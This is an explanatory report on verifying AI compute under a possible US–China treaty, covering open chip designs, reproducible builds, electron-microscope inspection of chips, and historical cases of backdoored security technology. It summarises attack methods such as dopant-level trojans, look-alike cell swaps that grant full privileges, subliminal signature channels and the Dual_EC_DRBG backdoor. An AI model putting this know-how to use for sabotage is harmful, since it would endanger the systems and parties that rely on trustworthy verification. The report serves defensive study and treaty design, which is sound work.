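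Lucid has plans and targets but no results yet. It acknowledges that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to scale the system to 100,000 chips, and that the result will not be ready for a treaty. According to *Lucid Computing*, a page from the research training programme MATS, the company also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open industry standard for proving which country's jurisdiction a chip is in.

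### Designs that another country could build

OpenTitan and Caliptra, the possible starting points for the guarantee processor, have gone furthest in releasing hardware designs. Both check a machine's software before it runs, but neither verifies compliance with an AI treaty by itself. A Chinese laboratory could read their circuit descriptions, simulate them and look for flaws without asking permission.

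OpenTitan is also evidence that a company can build a business on a published design. SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025) describes a start-up, founded by OpenTitan's founder, whose main product is a commercial chip based on the design. Caliptra has larger backers. Google, AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft lead the project, according to Antmicro, an engineering company that works on its testing.

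Outsiders cannot always repeat a chip's tests, even when its circuits are public. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification* explains that some tests of Caliptra's processor core cannot run on open-source tools alone. The open-hardware alliance describes a system that runs closed tools where necessary and releases only the results, such as whether a test passed and how much of the design it covered. A reviewer who doubted those results would need the same closed tools or would have to write new tests.

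Some verification software is also available to run and change. The Linux Foundation has taken over TRACE, which has an open specification and example code for producing evidence of what an AI system ran. TRACE serves companies and regulators rather than treaty inspectors. *Fides* is closer to treaty verification. It is an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes packets and checks that a data centre is only running finished models. Anyone can look for mistakes in its logic, but software tests cannot show whether someone could tamper with a physical tap.

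### The Nvidia hardware underneath

Amodo's and Lucid's pilots both depend on Nvidia chips, whose circuits are proprietary. To verify which model is loaded, Lucid relies partly on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running. If the program that checks these statements is open source, outsiders can confirm that it handles the signatures properly, but they cannot see how the chip protects its signing key or measures the software.

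Fleet-monitoring software, which collects readings from many chips at once, has the same limitation. With open code, the operator of a Chinese data centre could see which readings the program sends abroad, which would help with certification. But an American inspector would still depend on the chip and its firmware for accurate readings.

Closed hardware limited Amodo's hashing tests. Amodo hoped that an Nvidia BlueField-3 network processor could do the work more cheaply than a server, but the processor's encryption hardware reached only 162 billion bits per second. A faster mode checks packets as they pass through, but it gives software only a pass or fail result. To get the fingerprint that Amodo needs, software must also copy the whole packet into memory, which removes the advantage. Only Nvidia could change this in the hardware.

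Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a similar problem with the copper cables inside server racks. A tap could copy the traffic within a switch chip such as Nvidia's NVSwitch only if the manufacturer changed the chip. Optical links are easier to tap because a glass splitter can copy the light without the chip maker's help. Cankaya estimates that optical taps inside the data centre would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, compared with less than 0.01% for taps on its external connections.

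Researchers can still attack closed chips they have bought. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers money for attacks on existing security features, including secure boot and attestation on chips such as the H100. Longview is particularly interested in flaws that no update can fix.

| Project | Funder or backer | What is public | What is private or missing | Who can review it | Chinese participants |
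|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG | ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports | Reports and design options | A finished design | Anyone can read the reports | Unconfirmed |
| RAND, Oxford and MIRI work | The three institutions | Reports, a draft architecture and a gateway specification | Chip logic and a tested device | Anyone; MIRI's draft invites criticism | Unconfirmed |
| Amodo's H200 pilot | Not stated | Methods, measurements and a correction | The complete design; no code release announced | Readers of the published experiments | None named |
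| Lucid Computing's H100 testbed | A government-funded institute hosts it; other funding not stated | Plans and targets; open architecture and attack results promised | Models, customer data and sensitive infrastructure details | The institute's attack team, then anyone | None named |
| OpenTitan | The non-profit lowRISC hosts it | Circuit designs | Companies may keep details of their own products private | Anyone | Unconfirmed |
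| Caliptra | Google, AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft lead it | Circuit designs and test results | Closed tools used in some tests | Anyone | Unconfirmed |
| Attestation on Nvidia's AI chips | Nvidia | Signed statements that customers can check | Chip circuits and signing keys | Researchers can attack chips they buy | Unconfirmed |

### Funders, China and secret work

Funders can influence how much developers publish. Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million in its funding round. For software that checks a chip's location, it would ideally fund either an open-source version or an organisation able to sell the checks as a service. Selling a service might get the technology into use sooner, but a rival state might be able to buy the product and not inspect it. Longview also requires people who attack a new device to coordinate closely with its developers, which gives them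 better access and information but less independence than Lucid's attack team has.

Longview's funding round was open to applicants from all countries, so Chinese engineers could apply. Chinese and Western scholars co-wrote the paper by Shih, Song and colleagues, but a joint paper does not give either side a device to test.

Public projects reveal little about classified ones. IFP complained that no organisation was in charge, but that is a gap in public leadership and does not rule out secret research. Lucid's testbed is at least one case where a government pays for the attackers and still lets them publish what they find.

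## Can an auditor confirm that a device matches its published design?

A Chinese engineer could read OpenTitan's whole published design and still not know whether the chip that an American company delivers matches it. A compiler turns the source code into firmware, other software turns the circuit description into a layout, a factory makes the chip, and people transport and install it. Someone could make a malicious change at any of these steps without touching the published files. An auditor therefore has to check every step, and checking the physical steps is slower and less certain than checking the software ones.

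### From source code to firmware

Programmers write firmware as human-readable source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the chip runs. An auditor who has approved the source code wants to know that the machine code in the device came from it. Compiling the source again and comparing the two versions may not confirm this, because compilers often add details such as the date or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer. Two copies compiled from the same source can therefore differ in many places, and a backdoor could be in any of those places.

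Reproducible builds let auditors check whether compiled software matches its published source code. Developers specify the exact version of the compiler and every other tool, and remove or standardise dates, folder names and the order of files, so that independent parties who compile the same code get identical files. American and Chinese engineers could each compile the code on their own computers and compare hashes of the files, leaving out the maker's signature, which only the maker can produce. It is best to arrange this from the start, since British reviewers of Huawei's equipment had great trouble matching the code they had read to the products in use.

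Identical files do not prove that the code is harmless. A compiler can insert a backdoor of its own, and everyone who uses that compiler will get the same compromised file. One remedy is to build the compiler twice, starting from two unrelated older compilers, and check that the final versions are identical.

The auditor also has to confirm that the device runs the approved file. Secure boot is meant to ensure this, and a related feature, rollback protection, should reject older versions with known flaws. But Petrie and Aarne describe a common physical attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the false firmware, so confidence in the software depends on the hardware.

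### From circuit description to layout

The published description of a chip such as OpenTitan specifies what its circuits should do. Design software turns this description into a layout, which the factory uses to make the chip. The software selects standard cells (small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation such as AND or NOT), places them and connects them with wires. An auditor can use separate software to check that the layout does what the description specifies, as chip designers routinely do to catch mistakes. Some of these tools are proprietary, and the factory may own the internal drawings of the cells.

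This check matters because later inspection only compares the chip with the layout. If the layout already contains a hardware trojan (a malicious change to the circuits), a chip that matches the layout exactly will contain it too. The inspection experiments below all assume that the layout had no trojan. Open publication helps because anyone can look for a trojan in the files before the factory starts work.

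Once both sides accept the layout, they can record its hash and ask the factory to confirm that it received the same file. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend controls of this kind, along with access restrictions and change logs, as the first line of defence. These controls would stop an outsider who swapped the file on its way to the factory, but not a factory that accepted the right file and made something else.

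### Comparing real chips with their layouts

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well inspectors could catch a factory that had departed from a chip's design. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations. One team made ten changes to each chip's layout, adding or replacing single cells at random positions, and the other team had to find them. The first team changed the layouts because nobody could alter the finished chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. The chips then differed from the layouts just as they would if a factory had cheated.

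The inspectors ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells, then photographed the cells with a scanning electron microscope. For the 65-nanometre chip, they joined 4,225 images into one. Software lined up the picture with the layout, cropped the image of each cell and compared it with that of another cell with the same label. This required only a list of which cell should be where, not the factory's internal drawings of the cells. A factory could therefore keep those drawings private and still let others check its chips.

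| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of 40 changes, a good result when only about one cell in 85,000 was different. The false alarms are manageable because a person can check 367 suspicious cells much more easily than 1.5 million. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips, and a cleaner laboratory would prevent many of these. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where the images were noisier and the cells more alike.

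Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a different method. Their software locates the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and compares their pattern with the average pattern from up to 50 cells of each type. It found every replaced cell on all four chips, including the three cells that the first method had missed. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software counted bright flaws in the images as vias. The two methods make different mistakes, so inspectors would do best to use both.

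AI could improve the software further. Dorschel and colleagues cite a machine-learning method that builds protected training cells into a chip, so the software can learn what genuine cells look like without a second chip known to be clean. But faster analysis would save little time. On the 28-nanometre chip, imaging took 36 hours and analysis with Puschner and colleagues' software took about four, so even instant analysis would have shortened the work by only about 10%.

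### Changes that look right

Puschner and colleagues placed their changes at random, but a real attacker would choose changes that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues therefore searched the four sets of cells for pairs that do different things but look the same from the back. They found five pairs with identical via patterns at 28 nanometres, one at 40, one at 90 and none at 65, although some of the 65-nanometre pairs came very close. In most of the identical pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. For example, one passes a signal on unchanged, while the other turns 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s.

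To test whether this was enough for a serious attack, Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest level of access. In a guarantee processor, an ordinary program could then read the signing key. They did not manufacture the altered chips. A thorough functional test might expose this trojan, because the processor would allow operations it should block. A trojan that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would be harder to find but would require more changes.

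Designers can make swapped cells detectable by setting their software to avoid any cell that looks identical to another. An attacker could still put one of the banned cells into the chip, but it would look different from the cell shown there in the layout. For the 28-nanometre processor, banning nine types of cell increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. Designers have to exclude these cells before manufacture, which is another reason to publish the layout early.

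Some changes to a chip do not affect its visible pattern. Chip makers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) shows that changing only the dopants in a few transistors can fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 without changing the wires or the shapes of the transistors.

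They applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for uses such as cryptographic keys. By fixing most of the generator's internal memory at values known only to the attacker, they left just 32 bits unpredictable, the same weakness as in the TETRA radio cipher. The output still passed standard statistical tests for randomness. The chip also tests itself at startup by comparing a 32-bit checksum with the expected value, but an attacker could use simulations to find fixed values that gave the right checksum. A verification device with such a generator might create a signing key that its saboteur could guess.

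Becker and colleagues' second trojan left a circuit's results unchanged but made its power use depend on a secret key. In simulations, someone who knew about the trojan could recover the key from the power readings, while several common attacks by people who did not know about it worked no better than before. In a data centre, the host supplies the electricity, so a host that had also influenced the factory could use its own power meter to recover the inspector's signing key.

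Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal altered dopants, partly disproving Becker and colleagues' view that inspectors would find them extremely difficult to see. They used a 180-nanometre chip whose circuits relied on altered dopants, originally to stop competitors from copying the circuits. They polished the chip down to the layer where the wires meet the transistors and scanned it with the microscope. The beam charges the surface, and contacts that can draw replacement electrons from a larger area of silicon appear brighter. The images distinguished all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon, although an optical microscope showed almost no difference.

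At least for older chips, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is therefore too pessimistic in calling such trojans nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. The main difficulty is cost, because distinguishing all four combinations takes four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small encryption circuit would need 77 images at the lower magnification, which implies up to 1,232 at the higher one. The equipment is still improving. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), a conference talk, describes a machine that combines the microscope with the tool that removes the chip's layers, which keeps air from contaminating the sample between the two steps. But Dorschel and colleagues expect dopant imaging of a whole chip to be costly and difficult.

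### How many devices to take apart

Imaging a chip in this way destroys it, so auditors can inspect only a sample. Suppose a factory delivers *N* devices, someone has altered *k* of them, and the auditors choose *n* at random to take apart. Each altered device has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

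*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)).

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device among 10,000, auditors have to take apart about 300 if 100 are altered and about 2,600 if 10 are. If only one is altered, they have to take apart 9,500, which leaves 500 to install. The 1-in-1,000 sample that Aarne and Petrie suggest would be ten devices. If 100 devices were altered, that sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

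The cost depends greatly on which device the auditors destroy. If each device were an AI chip worth $30,000, a sample of 2,600 would cost $78 million, excluding microscope time. If each were a separate processor worth $100, the sample would cost $260,000, and microscope time would be the main expense. At 36 hours per processor, examining all 2,600 would take one microscope almost 11 years, or ten microscopes about 13 months. A sample of 300 would take one microscope about 15 months.

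An auditor can test a smaller share of a large order than of a small one. If 1% of the devices are altered, a random sample of about 300 will probably include at least one of them, whether the order is for 10,000 devices or a million. This favours one big production run for many countries over separate small ones.

The number of chips auditors need to examine also depends on how an attacker alters them. A factory prints circuits using masks, which work like stencils, and a change to a mask appears in every chip made with it. Taking apart a single chip would then be enough, provided the change was visible. To alter only ten chips, the attacker would probably have to use a second set of masks or swap the chips after manufacture. Auditors could therefore check the masks by examining a few chips very thoroughly, including their dopants, and look for swapped chips by inspecting a larger sample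 more quickly.

All these calculations assume that auditors can recognise an altered chip by looking at it. If dust or noise hid the change in a random half of the chips, the auditors would have to double the sample. If the altered cells looked exactly like the originals, taking apart all 10,000 devices would not reveal the change. Banning look-alike cells should therefore take priority over buying more microscopes.

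### From the sample to the installed device

Auditors take apart only a sample of the devices, and the data centre uses the others. The sample is evidence about those other devices only if nobody could predict which ones the auditors would choose and nobody swapped any afterwards. The two sides could choose the sample with a joint coin flip like the one in Cankaya's gateway, ideally after the devices arrive at the data centre. Aarne and Petrie also propose sending the processors to randomly chosen test sites, shipping them in tamper-evident packaging and giving each customer a random selection. Random selection would prevent a state that had corrupted one batch from arranging to buy it.

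Each installed device still needs an identity that a counterfeit cannot copy. The device could prove that it holds a secret key, or engineers could measure tiny accidental variations in its circuits, which act as a fingerprint, at the factory and again on arrival. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes such fingerprints as a useful extra layer, but unlikely to protect an unguarded device against a state any time soon.

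Inspecting every device without damaging it would be better, but the available methods are limited. Infrared light passes through silicon but shows less detail than an electron microscope. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images, but so far this has required a particle accelerator. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) concludes that the most definitive methods are too slow and expensive to apply to every device, so laboratories usually keep them for small samples and suspicious parts.

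Comparing a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be clean is quicker, but it can miss small trojans. According to Becker and colleagues, such comparisons can typically find a trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the size of the whole design. On a chip with 1.5 million cells, that means roughly 150 to 1,500 cells, while the attack on Ibex changed two or three. Proving that a chip is clean also destroys it, so inspectors would have to measure its power use before taking it apart.

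### Why simple, old-fashioned chips are easier to check

Chips made with older processes have larger features, which are easier to photograph and less likely to be hidden by a speck of dust. They also seem to have fewer cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues scored the similarity of cells that an attacker could swap, with 1 meaning identical. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink further. This is plausible but uncertain, because they studied only one set of cells from each generation and the 40-nanometre set had fewer close matches than the two older ones. Current AI chips are several generations beyond 28 nanometres, so these experiments are weak evidence of how well inspection would work on them.

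Larger chips also take longer to examine. Puschner and colleagues examined only 0.96 square millimetres of their 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours. At the same speed, an 800-square-millimetre chip would take more than three years, and smaller features would probably slow the work further. Auditors could speed this up with many microscopes, but repeating the examination for hundreds of chips would be hard.

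These limits favour a separate guarantee processor over security features inside the AI chip. Its designers could choose an older manufacturing process, leave out everything it does not need and ban look-alike cells. For similar reasons, researchers have turned to old processors to check nuclear warheads. More countries can also make older kinds of chip, so a state that distrusted one factory could choose another. Cankaya avoids the problem by having each side rely only on processors it made itself.

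Petrie and Aarne point out that putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip itself would prevent anyone from diverting AI chips before the processor is added, because the factory would print both with the same masks. They suggest giving the processor its own clearly separated area with a published design. But auditors would then have to inspect that area at the AI chip's tiny feature size and destroy an expensive chip for each inspection.

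A separate processor has the opposite weakness, because an attacker might disconnect or bypass it. Its work may also need more computing power than a simple chip can offer. Designers could then divide the work much as Cankaya does, with a small chip on an older process holding the keys and checking the results of a faster one. They could also use an FPGA. Its circuits repeat in a regular pattern, and engineers configure them only after manufacture, so the factory would not know which part would hold the signing key. Auditors would still have to check the configuration file, but they could use the same methods as for firmware.

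## Why states distrust security technology supplied by others

A government may refuse a chip because of who supplied it, even if an inspector has spent months confirming that the chip matches its published design. Officials who would have to approve a rival's verification device know of cases in which suppliers of security technology spied on its users, and of others in which buyers stayed away although nobody had proved any spying.

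### Crypto AG's cipher machines

For decades, many governments encrypted their messages with machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly ran the company. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) traces their partnership to a top-secret agreement made in Munich in 1970. Crypto Museum, whose researchers advised the journalists who exposed the operation, says the agencies first kept strong machines from some countries and later manipulated what Crypto AG sold. Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) reported that the CIA read the messages of allies as well as adversaries.

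According to Gizmodo, the operation supplied roughly 40% of the foreign government communications that US intelligence intercepted in the 1980s, and 90% of those that the BND intercepted. The Daily Beast says the BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, while the CIA did not sell the company's assets until 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the full story in February 2020.

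Crypto AG's machines were proprietary, so outside cryptographers had no published design to study, and customers relied heavily on the company's reputation and Swiss neutrality. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had Western ties and never became customers. For Chinese officials, the lesson is that suspicion protected their country from the spying that more trusting governments exposed themselves to when they bought the machines. The case also weakens any proposal to reassure both sides by having a company in a neutral country make the verification devices. The parties would have to know who owned the company and who influenced its engineers, and keep checking for as long as it supplied them.

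### A suspected backdoor in a published standard

Publishing the design makes this kind of deception harder, but people still used Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator that Aarne and Petrie cite as a warning, even though its design was public. Anyone who can predict a generator's numbers can usually work out the keys that computers make from them.

The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step, it multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output and multiplies *P* by *s* to produce the next secret number. This multiplication is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, so seeing the output *sQ* does not reveal *s*. But suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can multiply the output by *d* and get

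*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which gives the next secret number and therefore everything the generator produces afterwards. The standard cuts a few digits off each output, but too few to prevent this.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes what happened after the whole design appeared in a draft American standard in June 2004. That October, John Kelsey of the US standards agency NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where *Q* had come from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, which is the kind of secret that would open a backdoor. He added that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of choosing *Q* and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. By January 2005, two researchers at the company Certicom had discovered the possible backdoor. When the question came up among the standard's drafters,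 the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

NIST adopted the standard in June 2006 anyway. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced the possible backdoor in August 2007, and by the end of that year most academic cryptographers considered the generator discredited. NIST kept it, saying there was no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. It also emerged that dozens of commercial software libraries offered the generator and that the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. NIST did not drop the generator until 2014.

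Publication therefore helped experts find the problem but did little to stop people from using the product. Most people who bought software containing the generator had probably never heard of the criticism. A treaty partner would be in a much stronger position, because its experts would read the criticism and it could refuse to install the device. The generator's design was also only partly open, because the method of choosing the public constants *P* and *Q* remained classified. Aarne and Petrie's demand that designers justify their choices should therefore cover every such constant in a verification device, preferably with a method that other people could repeat. The parties could also agree in advance that nobody may install a device while a serious technical objection remains unanswered.

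### Ten hidden bits in a missile treaty

The closest precedent for AI verification hardware is a device for which the United States was the host and the Soviet Union the inspector. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos contained them. According to a more detailed account in ScienceBlogs (2018), the Americans would keep only 100 missiles in the field and constantly drive trucks between the silos, some carrying missiles and others dummies. The Soviets would have to attack all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying the missiles.

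Each silo would contain a sealed unit with a Soviet-built cryptographic module and sensors to detect a missile. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would send back a signed reply of "missile" or "no missile". The Soviets could check the signatures to make sure the Americans had not forged the replies, then count the full silos. The Americans could read every reply before it left to make sure it did not reveal the silo's location. The design therefore appeared to provide certification for the Americans, as host, and authentication for the Soviets, as inspector.

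Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, the US national laboratory that was helping to design the hardware, realised that a reply could hide information even from someone who could read it. If a message can have more than one valid signature, the choice of signature can carry a second message to anyone who knows the code. Two possible signatures can hide one bit of information, and 1,024 can hide ten bits, which is enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own number. The Soviet module could therefore have revealed which silo each reply came from, and an attack would have had to hit only the 100 full ones.

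*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows why the host would have trouble noticing a hidden channel. In the simplest version, the sender has two secret keys instead of one. Whichever key the sender uses, the host's own key recovers the expected message, so the host correctly concludes that the message contains nothing extra. Only the intended receiver can tell which secret key produced it. Simmons had shown earlier that detecting such a channel could be as difficult as breaking the cipher.

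In Simmons's original scheme, each hidden bit made the messages easier to forge. If a 16-bit authentication code concealed ten bits, only six would be left to protect the message, and a forger's chance of guessing the code would rise from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64. Some types of digital signature avoid this drawback because they contain spare information that does not contribute to security. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular types could conceal a couple of hundred bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The signature on a single report from an AI data centre could therefore leak the key that protects a model.

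According to ScienceBlogs, all the experts had approved the missile system before Simmons saw it, and the NSA accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States abandoned the scheme because of its cost, so nobody found out whether the NSA was right. One of the blog's readers doubts that Simmons remembered the treaty correctly and suspects that the plan involved a different missile, the MX, but this does not affect the cryptography.

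The two governments were supposed to agree on the unit's design, but that would not have protected the Americans as long as the Soviets controlled the module that produced the signatures. The problem can be fixed by using a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, or by having both sides generate any random numbers together, as in Cankaya's gateway. Either fix is straightforward once someone notices the problem. It is more worrying that the official reviewers missed it, while a cryptographer who had not worked on the protocol saw it immediately. This is a strong argument for showing a device to people outside the two governments' own teams.

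### Two ciphers that ISO refused

Dual_EC_DRBG also made it harder for later NSA designs to gain acceptance, even though nobody had found a backdoor in them. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. The following year, the United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which had earlier standardised Dual_EC_DRBG.

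The resistance came largely from American allies. Menn (2017) reported in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel suspected that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. "I don't trust the designers," said the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman. A British delegate, Chris Mitchell, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but agreed that trust in US government participants had disappeared.

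Anyone could study the ciphers, and academics did so for years, but the delegates lacked the designers' reasoning. They particularly wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds, the number of times a cipher repeats its basic scrambling step. Extra rounds provide a safety margin against better attacks but make the cipher slower. In 2017 the NSA finally supplied a 22-page explanation, which put the margin at more than 25% for every version. Experts combined figures from elsewhere in the document and calculated a margin of no more than 18.2% for any version of Speck. The designers replied that the experts had misunderstood.

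According to participants, the NSA's delegates also refused to say at a meeting in Berlin that October whether the agency had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The NSA did say in a written statement that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. The other delegates had no way to check this, and the agency had kept quiet about Dual_EC_DRBG.

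ISO normally needs a two-thirds majority to advance a disputed proposal. In early 2017 the ciphers won 15 votes to 8, one vote short. They passed later that year by 15 to 7, but opponents still had unresolved objections, and the next vote was 14 to 8. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group did not have enough confidence in the ciphers, but it stressed that it was not calling them insecure.

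The refusal was partial. In November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. People who distrust a supplier may still accept its technology for some purposes.

Simon and Speck were also easier to reject because the delegates could do without them. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Menn that similar ciphers already existed and that there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed new ones. Governments negotiating an AI treaty might have only one workable device and so might tolerate more doubt about it, but they would also be risking more than the contents of a radio tag. American engineers who want Chinese reviewers to accept a device should expect to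 disclose which attacks they tried on it, even if they have published every circuit.

### American distrust of Chinese equipment

American officials also distrust Chinese equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged American companies not to buy network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Its public report did not demonstrate a backdoor, though the committee kept some evidence classified. It argued that Chinese law would require the companies to help if their government asked for access, and that they had not been frank about their relations with the state. The committee also thought that reviewers had almost no chance of finding every flaw a clever insider had planted in a complex product.

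Huawei has always denied having backdoors. Its designs are proprietary, but it has let British reviewers read its source code at a special centre. In February 2020, the same month that the Crypto AG story broke, American officials told reporters that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through interfaces intended for police wiretaps. Huawei denied this too, and the officials published no technical evidence, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the US government knows of a hidden feature or is mainly worried that China could add one.

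The restrictions have since spread beyond telephone networks. The Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment in November 2022. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to phase Chinese connectivity hardware and automated-driving software out of new cars. Xiao describes limits on Chinese robots and power inverters that follow the same reasoning. Unlike a car or an inverter, a Chinese network tap in an American data centre would have to send information to China to do its job, and it would sit beside some of the most valuable AI models in the world.

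The committee's argument about Chinese law is particularly hard for engineers to answer. They can address the worry that a device contains a flaw by publishing the design and letting reviewers examine it and take samples apart. But a clean inspection today is only partly reassuring if a government could force the supplier to add a flaw later. The host would also need control over updates and repairs, or a device that the supplier could not change after installation.

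### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China used similar reasoning against an American company in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says the regulator also told the company to submit supporting materials. The regulator justified the summons by citing its duty to protect Chinese users' data.

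The regulator gave two reasons for concern in a statement quoted by TRT World. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* links the lawmakers' call to a bipartisan US bill from May 2025. Neither reason shows that an H20 contained such a feature. The regulator may also have had other motives, since discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips helps Chinese chipmakers and puts pressure on Washington.

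An Nvidia spokesperson immediately denied the allegation, saying in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that the company's chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. Reber, writing on Nvidia's behalf in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, said that its chips do not and should not have such features. Nvidia compared proposals for them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, and distinguished them from optional software that the user controls. But the H20's circuits are proprietary, so Chinese engineers could not check the denial by reading the design. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to deny the allegation even if it was true.

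### Location checks in the US defence bill

The American proposals that alarmed the Chinese regulator have moved closer to becoming law. The May 2025 bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for the covered chips that companies export. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip or regular visits to count the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill does not require surprise visits, so companies could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

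The chip industry and one of the bill's supporters have given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

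Chinese officials who doubted Nvidia's denial in 2025 could easily take Foster's account as confirmation that Nvidia's chips already track their owners, although being able to build such a feature does not mean that the company has built it.

In November 2026 the bill was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cited a Politico report that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of stronger chip restrictions for the first time. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that negotiators expected to release the text within days.

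A Chinese host might find it hard to distinguish a location check from a backdoor, even though a check that Congress debates in public is not secret. The host would know that the chip sent a location signal but not whether the signal contained anything else, the same problem Simmons found in the missile system. The Commerce Department could reduce this suspicion by choosing visits and inventories, which add nothing to the chip. If it chose location signals, Chinese officials would first see on-chip verification used as a tool for enforcing American export controls, and might later reject similar technology in a treaty.

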